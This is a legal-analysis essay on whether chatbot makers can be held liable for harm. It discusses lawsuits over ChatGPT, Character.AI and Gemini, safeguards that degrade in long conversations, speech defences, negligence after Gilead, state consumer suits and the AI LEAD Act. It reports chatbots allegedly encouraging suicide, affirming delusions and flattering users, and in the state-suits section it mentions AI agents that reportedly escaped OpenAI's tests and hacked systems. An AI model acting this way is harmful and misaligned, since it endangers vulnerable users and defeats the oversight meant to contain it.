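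Elsewhere, the same lawyers accept that degradation is "certainly an issue with ChatGPT" but call OpenAI's emphasis on it "a distraction meant to conceal the real problem", by which they mean the removal of the refusal rule. They add that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange.

This makes tactical sense because the family wants punitive damages and alleges that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of minors. Deleting a rule on a known date is much better evidence of that than a technical weakness nobody wanted. But if the safeguards failed in a first exchange, the length of the conversation did not cause that failure, and OpenAI's lawyers can quote the family's own words to argue that degradation had little to do with Adam's death.

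### Lines v. OpenAI

One might have expected a later complaint to focus on long conversations. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued in San Francisco in the summer of 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt in March 2025 (*Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*; Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Lines survived after almost two weeks in hospital.

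Lines does not plead the failure of safeguards in long conversations as a separate defect. His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission only as background, at the end of a passage about flattery. Their list of defects repeats the Raines' list almost word for word, and they leave out the Raines' argument that consumers do not expect safeguards to degrade. They come closest to pleading the defect when they allege, in a passage about disability, that extended use was especially unsafe for people with serious mental health disorders.

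This is a missed opportunity, because Lines's story fits the theory rather well. He first used ChatGPT in 2023, for a poem about a pizzeria, and then used it once or twice a month. In January 2025, when he uploaded a picture of a medical symptom, it suggested seeing a professional. By March he was spending hours with it and believed that he was Jesus Christ, which it allegedly confirmed. In late April, when he asked about severe nerve pain, it told him the pain was proof of his divinity and, he alleges, did not suggest a doctor.

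Even here, length is only one possible explanation. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o during those months, and Lines's messages changed a great deal. His lawyers would need a controlled experiment to separate these causes.

His best evidence that a safer design was possible is an exchange from October 2025. Three days after OpenAI announced an update for sensitive conversations, he again asked to speak with God, and GPT-4o replied that it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being". The exchange suggests that OpenAI could make the model answer more firmly by then, though not necessarily in March.

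Some of the numbers in the complaint need correcting. The lawyers conclude from a 27% score on difficult mental health conversations that GPT-4o was probably giving unsafe or undesirable answers in about 73% of critical interactions. But OpenAI reported that score for GPT-5, on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The lawyers also calculate that about 800,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania, based on 0.07% of 800 million weekly users. The correct figure is 560,000, which is still large.

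Lines also cites a California statute, Civil Code section 1714.46, which stops a developer from arguing in its defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. He still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Both *Raine* and *Lines* are in the San Francisco Superior Court, where one judge is handling most of the California litigation. Seven of the first eight sets of plaintiffs asked for this arrangement and OpenAI supported them, but the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026), and the cases became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431.

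The order covered twelve suits: *Raine*, *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin*, *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. Five of the first eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the plaintiffs sued over harm to themselves. The lawyers who asked for coordination described a shared theory of defect based on memory, human-like manners, flattery and constant availability, but they did not list weakening safeguards.

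Coordination also delayed the cases. Judge Murphy paused all of them until a trial judge was in place, which kept OpenAI from proceeding with a demurrer. By late July the group had grown to about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court the number could reach 50 or more, and that the judge began planning for litigation that may last years.

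Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October. The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly over allegedly false claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

As far as public reports show, the court had not ruled on a demurrer, decided anything on the merits or set a trial date by 1 December, when The San Francisco Focal counted 33 suits. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* fairly describes the coordination as "a significant procedural development". The judge found the cases complex and suitable for handling together, but did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective or even whether it was a product.

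A ruling on long conversations might not settle all of the suits. Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for hours a day, but Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had what his father describes as "a few conversations" over three months. His father, who filed one of the October suits, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A defect theory that depends on conversations of hundreds of turns may not help the Habib family much.

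### From "sometimes fails" to "defective"

The last step of the argument is the weakest. OpenAI's concession that its safeguards sometimes fail late in a conversation does not by itself show a design defect, because every safety device fails sometimes. A company that publishes how often its smoke alarms miss fires has not admitted that their design is defective. Knowing about a failure rate does not make it a defect either, though that knowledge may matter a great deal to a negligence claim. Under either design test, the jury needs something to compare the product with.

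GPT-4o's score of 73.5% shows how hard it is to decide what failure rate makes a product defective. The model fell short on about a quarter of the test, which sounds indefensible in a category where a wrong answer can help someone die. But GPT-5, which later scored 89% on requests for self-harm instructions, still failed on about one in nine. If the first score proves a defect, it isn't obvious why the second doesn't, and neither the Raines' lawyers nor Lines's propose a threshold.

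Evidence of degradation helps here because the plaintiff can compare ChatGPT's answers late in a conversation with its earlier ones. But the plaintiff would still have to propose an alternative design, since a short conversation is not one in itself. The design might limit the length of risky conversations or restart them, and the plaintiff would have to justify what users would lose.

The consumer-expectations test avoids that problem, so the Raines' short argument about safety features degrading may matter more than its length suggests. Most people would probably be surprised to learn that a chatbot's protections weaken the longer they confide in it. OpenAI can reply that the public has no settled idea of how safe a text generator should be five hundred messages into a conversation. It's hard to predict which view a jury would take.

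The scale of ChatGPT's use makes the judgement even harder. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If only 1% of them received a dangerous answer, there would be 12,000 such cases a week, which a plaintiff would call an intolerable risk. OpenAI could argue that a blunter safeguard would have cut off many of the other 99% from conversations that were doing them no harm.

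A plaintiff who relies on degradation alone would need an expert to show how often the safeguards failed in the version at issue, and how much less often another design would have failed. The Raines' lawyers can avoid much of this by attacking the instructions OpenAI wrote. A juror needs no statistics to understand the complaint that ChatGPT would refuse to copy out a book but was instructed to keep talking about suicide.

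## The case that a chatbot's answers are speech or a service, not a defective product

Developers argue that the chatbot lawsuits fall outside product liability because the alleged injuries came from words, and courts have long refused to treat words as products. They add that online software is a service, and that damages for what a chatbot writes would suppress lawful speech that its users have a right to receive. A judge who accepted all these arguments would not decide whether weakening safeguards are a defect.

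Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk with invented characters, made this argument in January 2025, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the *Garcia* suit. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarises its two main points. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, and that product liability does not cover services or intangible ideas anyway. It likened the suit to earlier ones over music, films, television and video games, which courts had dismissed. *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds "a mountain" of precedent for the first point. It also explains the argument that users'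 rights are at stake because Garcia wanted a court order that would change how the chatbots work for everyone.

### Why courts separate ideas from products

In the leading case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after eating wild mushrooms they had relied on a reference book to identify. They sued the publisher in strict liability and lost in a federal appeals court. The judges reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023).

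*Winter* helps developers more than the better-known suits over violent entertainment. The readers in that case used the book as a practical guide, much as people use ChatGPT, and its mistake led directly to their injury.

Other courts have applied the same reasoning to newer media. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected product claims against companies whose games and films a 14-year-old had played and watched before shooting his classmates. In a later case, a family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide, blaming both a show that involved suicide and the recommendation system that allegedly pushed it to children. In 2022 the judge dismissed the product claim because without the show "there would be no claim".

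California courts have also relied on the First Amendment directly. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) describes a 1988 appeal over a suicide that the plaintiffs blamed on song lyrics. The appeals court threw out the suit because the plaintiffs could not show that the lyrics were both intended and likely to cause listeners' imminent suicide. No one alleges that OpenAI intended its users to kill themselves.

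Some precedents favour plaintiffs. In 1975 the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a death in a car crash after its broadcasts encouraged listeners to race through city streets for a prize. The court refused to excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". In 1985 a California appeal court allowed strict liability for an airport approach chart that left out the highest land near the runway, "contrary to its own design standards". The judges in *Winter* accepted that charts were different from books, and added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product too.

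That last remark fairly well describes a safeguard that stops working. However, *Winter* did not involve software, so the remark was not part of the decision, and the Los Angeles court gave it no weight.

A chatbot also differs from a book or a song because it writes for one reader and responds to what that reader tells it. The 1988 court stressed that the lyrics had gone out to the general public. But a plaintiff who relies on this difference may help the defense, because tailoring work to each customer is a traditional mark of a service.

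### What counts as a product

Most courts start from section 19 of the Restatement (Third), which defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as buildings and electricity, count if they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible personal property. Services do not count, even when sold commercially.

The drafters anticipated the question of whether software is a product but did not answer it. They noted that commercial law treats mass-marketed software as "goods" and software written for one customer as a service. ChatGPT has features of both. OpenAI supplies the same model to everyone, but the model runs on OpenAI's computers and writes a different answer for each user.

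Courts that stretch the definition of a product tend to consider the purpose of strict liability. Judges developed it for mass-produced goods whose buyers never dealt with the manufacturer, could not inspect what they bought and would struggle to prove carelessness. For similar reasons, a California court in 1985 treated electricity as a product after a 7,000-volt surge injured a woman at home. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case brought by someone whom a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff alleged that the app's design distracted drivers, and the court reasoned that this claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed.

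Other courts have called Facebook, Snapchat and Airbnb services, generally with little explanation. A company's own label for its software doesn't settle the matter either. Both of the 2023 courts refused to treat social media platforms as products merely because the companies used that word. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT in court as a "software-based service" should therefore carry little weight, and so should the argument in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, that OpenAI has itself called ChatGPT a product.

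The answer also depends on the state. Ohio limits product liability to tangible things. The parties in the federal social media litigation agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability.

### Two rulings on the same platforms

In October and November 2023, two judges in California considered nearly identical complaints against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Young users alleged that the companies had designed the platforms to addict them. Both judges let much of the litigation continue, but they disagreed about whether product liability applied.

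Judge Carolyn Kuhl, of the state court in Los Angeles, ruled on 13 October that the social media platforms were not products. She accepted that every user gets the same algorithm, but reasoned that it gives each of them a different experience, as a service does. She also thought that the two design-defect tests assume a "static thing" with a settled purpose. Jurors know what people expect of a lawn mower, but people want different things from social media. A grandmother wants family photographs, a business wants customers and a child wants videos of puppies.

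Her third reason was that the plaintiffs' real complaint was about the companies' conduct. They alleged that the companies had deliberately kept children online to sell advertising, and she thought ordinary negligence was a better way to judge that. She compared using product liability here to forcing a "four-dimensional peg" into a three-dimensional hole. She let a general negligence claim go ahead, and the litigation led to the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube.

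Kuhl dismissed all four product claims, including the two that the plaintiffs had framed as negligent design and negligent failure to warn. The Raines' first four claims have the same structure. If the San Francisco court followed her, the family might lose all four and have to restate the two negligence-based claims as ordinary negligence.

Her reasoning suits ChatGPT as a whole, since people use it for many different things, including homework, computer code, recipes and company. It suits a safeguard less well, because a safeguard has a single purpose, such as keeping the chatbot from encouraging suicide.

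A month later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Northern California, rejected what she called the parties' "all or nothing" approach. She asked whether each alleged defect resembled something tangible and whether it concerned the platform's workings or its content. She compared missing parental controls to missing locks on medicine bottles and televisions, and limits on session length to timers and alarms. She allowed product claims over both defects because they concerned how long and on what terms children used the apps, regardless of what they saw there.

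Her ruling also offers developers some support. The plaintiffs complained that the companies timed and clustered notifications to draw children back. Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment protected notifications of the companies' own content, because the claim would force the companies to change "when and how much they publish speech". A chatbot's answers are also text that the company's own system sends to the user.

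Neither ruling settles the question for ChatGPT. Kuhl's is a trial court decision, which does not bind other California judges, and Gonzalez Rogers applied Georgia and New York law to the product claims.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, wrote that he had fallen in love with one of them, and gave up basketball. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging with the character.

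On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida largely denied the motion to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. For the purposes of that motion, she accepted the complaint's allegations as true. She separated the allegations about content, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

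Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the conversations may have caused the harm, but that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

The weakness in this reasoning is that almost any harmful content is possible only because of an earlier design decision. The dangerous sentence in the mushroom book could reach readers only because the publisher had no adequate system for checking it. If that were enough for liability, the publisher would have lost *Winter*. Conway's distinction is sensible for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character writes. It's harder to apply to human mannerisms, because her examples included "Uhm" and "Heh", which are words on the screen.

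That is still one of the most useful parts of the ruling for a claim about degradation. Conway also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, the language model, which was allegedly defective because it was human-like. She was therefore willing, at least at this stage, to treat a general tendency in a model's output as a design flaw.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

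Conway agreed with Character Technologies that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue for the rights of young male customers. But the company also had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at this stage. She wrote that the company's lawyers had pointed out that the First Amendment protects video games and social media but had not explained what a chatbot has in common with them.

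Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that when a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to publish. If the company instead asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it's less clear that any person has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's second example.

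Garcia's lawyers overstated this part of the ruling. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) says that the outputs "are not protected speech" because no human intention lies behind them. Conway had left that question open, and had agreed with the company that the test for expressive intent, which Garcia relied on, is meant for cases about conduct.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), whose full title says the decision "Misses the Mark", strongly criticized the ruling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech group, prepared a brief urging Conway to let the company appeal immediately. FIRE argued that developers express themselves through how they train a model, that users do so through what they ask it, and that the First Amendment protects the whole process of creating and receiving speech. It did not argue that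 chatbots have rights of their own. The group warned that if output were not speech, governments would have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people.

That warning seems logically right to me, because a state that could freely regulate chatbot output could order a chatbot not to criticise the governor. But a court can avoid that result without exempting developers from liability, since the law already allows some claims over speech. A defamation claim, for example, depends on treating the chatbot's output as a statement. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations that its Bard chatbot had allegedly made (Claims Journal, 2026).

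If chatbot output is speech, developers have a stronger objection to design-defect claims in strict liability than to negligence claims, because strict liability doesn't require fault. In defamation cases, the Supreme Court has since 1974 required at least some fault before a publisher has to pay damages.

FIRE's argument about developers is also weakest when safeguards degrade. OpenAI described the unsafe answers late in long conversations as going against its safeguards, so it can hardly present them as its intended message. It would have to rely on its users' rights, and some users do have a real interest in keeping chatbots open to difficult subjects. A novelist writing about suicide, or someone who wants to talk about despair without being cut off, could lose lawful conversations if developers responded to liability by making their chatbots more cautious.

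### The settlement and the newer suits

Conway refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal. Rinkerman reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely secret terms. As a result, no appeal court reviewed her ruling, and no jury considered whether the app was defective. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like Garcia's may prove to be "false hope" for plaintiffs, or that plaintiffs' lawyers may instead "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The industry's extinction looks very unlikely now that leading developers earn tens of billions of dollars a year, but it is quite possible that the early victories will prove to be false hope.

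Plaintiffs have since extended the theory to Google's Gemini. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a family alleges that Gemini drove a Florida man to suicide after he started using it in August 2025, and that its tone changed once he began using its voice feature. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the case as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. The alleged change of tone could become a design claim if the family can show that the voice feature caused it and that it affected other users too.

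A North Carolina couple have also brought a product liability suit over Gemini, which they say coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide and was available on school-issued laptops. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to a federal court in California. If North Carolina law applies, the family may have no strict liability claim, even if the court treats software as a product.

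### Is a weakening safeguard a matter of design or content?

Suppose a plaintiff claims that a chatbot's safeguard stopped working after several hundred messages. An expert could describe this defect without quoting any answers, by saying that unsafe answers become more frequent as a conversation gets longer and that the same model produces this increase for every user. Put that way, the defect sounds like a fault in a mechanism. It also resembles the human mannerisms in *Garcia*, which Conway treated as design because the complaint concerned how the app generally behaved.

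The developer can fairly reply that calculating that rate requires someone to read the answers and decide which are unsafe because of what they say. As in the Netflix case, there would be no claim without the words. If the mushroom readers had proved that the publisher's fact-checkers grew tired and missed more errors in the later chapters, they would have shown a flaw in the process. But that flaw would have hurt them only through a false sentence, and *Winter* suggests that they would still have lost.

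The plaintiff's best answer is probably to compare the chatbot to the airport chart, which did not meet its makers' own standards. A court that held OpenAI to its own rules on self-harm would not have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to express. It would only ask why the company's safeguard worked in the first ten messages but not in the five-hundredth. The drawback is that this argument would not work against a developer that never installed a safeguard, because that developer would have no standard of its own to fall short of. A plaintiff would need another basis for suing it.

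Much also depends on the remedy the plaintiff proposes. Limiting the length of sessions, or restarting them, requires no judgement about what the chatbot has written. Gonzalez Rogers treated such limits like a timer. But a chatbot that stops after a set number of messages also publishes less, and she protected the notifications because restricting them would have reduced what was published. The timer comparison seems stronger to me if the user can start again, because the limit then interrupts the conversation without forbidding anything in it. Retraining the model to refuse certain requests as firmly late in a conversation as at the start is more clearly about content.

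The Raines' most vivid evidence, the removal of the refusal rule, is open to the objection that the family wants a court to dictate what a chatbot may discuss. The lack of an automatic stop, the instruction not to quit the conversation and the weakening of safeguards over time are less dramatic but easier to defend as complaints about design.

One of Judge Kuhl's reasons for preferring negligence also applies less well to degradation. She wrote that the addictive features of social media were "features" and not "bugs", so the court did not need a doctrine built for defects that nobody anticipated. Weakening safeguards are a bug and, at least until the developer learns of them, are much closer to the hidden flaws for which judges created strict liability. Her other objection, that the software behaves differently for each user, still applies fully, because degradation depends on what the user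 and the chatbot have already written.

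## The case for negligence, consumer protection or new statutes instead

Judge Kuhl rejected product liability for social media platforms but allowed a negligence claim, which led to a verdict against Meta and YouTube. That outcome appeals to people who think developers should be held responsible for weaknesses they know about, but who doubt that design-defect law is the right way to do it because of disputes over what counts as a product and how often a safeguard may fail. The alternatives are ordinary negligence, consumer-protection law and new legislation.

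### What a careful developer would have done

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. It applies to services as well as products. In a case about weakening safeguards, the jury would consider what a careful developer would have done. Such a developer might have tested long conversations before each release, cut risky sessions short while engineers worked on a fix, or told users that the safeguards weaken. The jury would weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of those precautions.

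Negligence fits a known weakness fairly well, because the jury can look at the company's conduct over time. OpenAI announced an improved model about two months after its August 2025 statement. A jury could decide whether reasonable care required it to move faster, or to restrict ChatGPT in the meantime, without choosing an acceptable failure rate. Negligence also protects a developer that looked for the weakness and responded sensibly, even if someone was still hurt.

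### The Gilead decision

The California Supreme Court made negligence a less certain route to liability in August 2026, when it decided the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. The litigation concerned two HIV drugs from Gilead Sciences. Federal regulators approved the older drug, TDF, in 2001. Gilead was also working on a related drug, TAF, and compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 people. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

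According to Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, about 24,000 people sued Gilead, alleging that its drug TDF had damaged their kidneys or bones. They said Gilead knew that TAF was safer and held it back to protect its sales of TDF. Gilead denied knowing this. The plaintiffs did not allege that TDF was defective, and they conceded that some patients and doctors preferred it. They argued that a company can be negligent for delaying an alternative it knows is safer.

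An appeal court accepted that theory in January 2024. On 3 August 2026 the Supreme Court rejected it and ordered judgment for Gilead, with six of the seven justices agreeing on the result. Justice Groban, writing for the majority, held that a drug maker owes no duty of care to users of a non-defective drug when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one.

Groban reasoned that a company cannot know from a small early trial that a new drug is safer. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, and a patient's doctor may prefer the old drug even if the new one is approved. Gilead had estimated that finishing the trials and getting TAF approved would cost about $100 million. Groban also worried that companies would stop studying backup drugs if a promising early result could later become evidence against them.

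The majority did not decide whether a manufacturer can ever be negligent without selling a defective product, but it expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers owe such a duty. Chief Justice Guerrero would have ruled out that duty for all manufacturers because the court had required a defect in negligence cases for decades. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that drug makers owe the same ordinary care as everyone else and that a jury should decide what Gilead knew. She pointed out that California juries already handle complicated scientific evidence in asbestos and medical malpractice cases.

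### What Gilead means for a chatbot

If a court decides that ChatGPT is a product, California precedent would require the family to prove a defective design or warning even in a negligence claim. This applies *Gilead* to chatbots by inference, but it weakens the usual argument for negligence. Lawyers recommend negligence partly because it does not require a finding that a chatbot is a product, yet the family could still face much of the argument it had hoped to avoid.

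If ChatGPT is a service, that precedent does not obviously apply, and section 1714 covers OpenAI as it does any other business. OpenAI could therefore lose the best defence *Gilead* offers by insisting that ChatGPT is a service. Its lawyers can still argue both positions in the alternative. They can also ask for an exception from the duty of care, on policy grounds like those the court accepted for drug makers.

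That exception would be harder to justify for chatbots. A developer does not need a regulator's approval to update its model, and no doctor chooses which version a user gets. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, a law firm's analysis, stresses how heavily the court relied on TAF being still untested and unapproved. Groban also wrote that moral blame, a factor in deciding whether a duty exists, attaches to a defendant with "actual knowledge of a known but hidden danger" who fails to take reasonable measures. That description closely fits a developer that knows its safeguards weaken and tells nobody.

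Much would depend on what the plaintiff says the developer should have done. A claim that OpenAI should have released GPT-5 sooner would closely resemble the claim against Gilead. The majority in that case warned that such a theory could expose a carmaker to liability for not offering automatic emergency braking earlier, although it left the rule for other industries undecided. The Raines have a stronger argument against the instruction for GPT-4o to stay in conversations about suicide, because it concerns the model OpenAI was offering at the time. They also allege a defect, a claim the Gilead plaintiffs had given up.

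Supporters of strict liability also object that negligence is too hard for the family to prove, because the evidence of what engineers knew, and when, is in the developer's files. A developer can also defend itself by showing that it did as much as its competitors. That defence is not conclusive, but it could be persuasive in an industry where other companies admit to the same problem.

A negligence claim does not avoid the free-speech defense either, and California courts reached different conclusions about that defense in the cases over song lyrics and the radio contest. A judge who thinks the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers is unlikely to change their mind because the claim is for negligence instead of a design defect.

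### The states' suits over claims of safety

A state can sue a company for deceiving consumers even if the company's products were not defective. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and Sam Altman of breaking the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public health or safety). The state objects to OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and to advertisements that do not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

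Florida's lawyers call ChatGPT a "product" in some paragraphs and write in another that chatbots provide "an online service". That inconsistency might damage a strict liability case, but it hardly matters to a consumer protection claim, because a company can mislead people about a product or a service. According to the privacy group EPIC, Florida has also asked the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care and to stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

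On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for the privacy profession, says the attorneys general want to try the cases before local juries. The approach has worked before. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states won $942 million on consumer-protection claims against Meta.

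Arizona's case, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises it, shows how much a consumer-protection suit can cover. The state alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deceived users by not telling them that ChatGPT's flattery and human-like manner could make them dependent on it. Other counts concern inadequate age checks and testing, unlicensed medical and legal advice, and hacking by AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests. Arkansas adds claims for negligence, public nuisance and defective design, so at least one state does not treat consumer protection as a replacement for product liability.

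Texas also sued in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state accuses OpenAI and Altman of breaking consumer-protection laws by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. The federal government may follow. On the day of the eight suits, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about their safeguards and marketing.

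### Why an undisclosed weakness fits the theory

Suppose a developer tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, while its own tests show that the safeguards fail more often in long conversations. To prove deception, a state would have to show that the assurance was likely to mislead parents about something important to them, and the chatbot's safety during the kind of use that worries them most would surely qualify. The state would not have to show that the failure rate made the design defective or that the weakness caused any particular death.

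A state could bring the same case against a developer that advertised its safeguards but left out what it knew about their limits. Arizona's omission claim is about dependency, but the same reasoning would apply. *Gilead* does not bar such a claim in California. The California Supreme Court wrote that patients may still be able to sue under consumer-protection law, and sometimes for fraud, if a company withheld important information or misled the public. The Raines also have an unfair business practices claim.

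A claim that OpenAI hid the weakness is strongest for the period before its August 2025 statement, though a state would need documents showing that OpenAI already knew. For the period afterwards, the state would have to argue that one post on the company's website did not correct the impression left by a large advertising campaign. That argument is reasonable, since few parents read technology companies' blogs, but OpenAI can answer that it published the information and that newspapers reported it widely.

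In its response to the eight states, OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. In August 2026 it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards. The company might also argue that no sensible person takes a general word like "safe" as a promise that nothing will ever go wrong. That defence would be stronger for a slogan than for a specific claim about how ChatGPT handles a teenager in crisis.

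The more serious weakness of consumer-protection law is that a company can correct a deception without making its product safer. OpenAI could stop calling ChatGPT safe, publish its failure rates and leave the model unchanged. A developer that had never promised anything would be harder to sue. The states suing OpenAI try to get around this by alleging unfair practices as well as false statements. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, along with civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

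Bereaved families might also get little from these cases, because civil penalties ordinarily go to the government. Counting Florida and Texas, judges in ten states could each issue a different order about the same model.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle some of these questions itself. On 29 September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products nationwide. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley argues that if parents can sue when a defective toy car injures their child, they should be able to sue over AI too.

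The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or, under strict liability, a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

The bill's definition of "design" fits weakening safeguards unusually well. It covers a system's known characteristics, how the developer trained and tested it, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it. A developer could not easily argue that degradation falls outside the design because no engineer planned it. The bill also covers foreseeable misuse, which would make very long conversations hard to exclude.

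The bill is less clear about what counts as a defect. For careless design, it nearly repeats the Restatement's rule, requiring the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design unless the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", which it does not define. For strict liability, it refers to a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" and does not define that either. Judges would have to decide whether strict liability also requires proof of an alternative design, which is probably the most important question in a case about degradation.

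Another problem is that the bill tests for a defect at the time of "sale or distribution". That makes sense for a toy car, which leaves the factory once, but OpenAI can change ChatGPT at any time. A court might treat each update, or even each conversation, as a new distribution, but the bill leaves this open.

The act would apply to suits filed after it became law, even over earlier injuries, so families who have already sued might try to file again under it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, notes that this raises fairness and due process concerns because companies could face liability under rules that did not exist when they acted. The sponsors also included a finding that the bill regulates products "without implicating expressive speech". A court would not have to accept that finding, because Congress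 cannot settle a First Amendment question by legislation.

It's also doubtful that the bill is an alternative to design-defect law. It would settle the dispute over what counts as a product, but questions about alternative designs and causation would remain, as would most of the other hard ones. Someone who thinks juries are badly placed to judge a language model's design would gain nothing from moving the trial to federal court. A statute that sets specific duties, as California's law on companion chatbots does, is more of an alternative.

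The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a legislative tracker, still listed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March, according to another tracker, PolicyRisk. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European directive

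The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states put into effect through their own legislation, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so courts there will not have to repeat the American argument over whether a program is too intangible to count as one. Lanphear (2025), a lawyer at Reed Smith, describes the AI LEAD Act, an American bill, as "taking a page from the EU playbook". Lanphear objects that the bill would overturn the majority rule in the United States, under which electronic data is not a product for purposes of strict liability.

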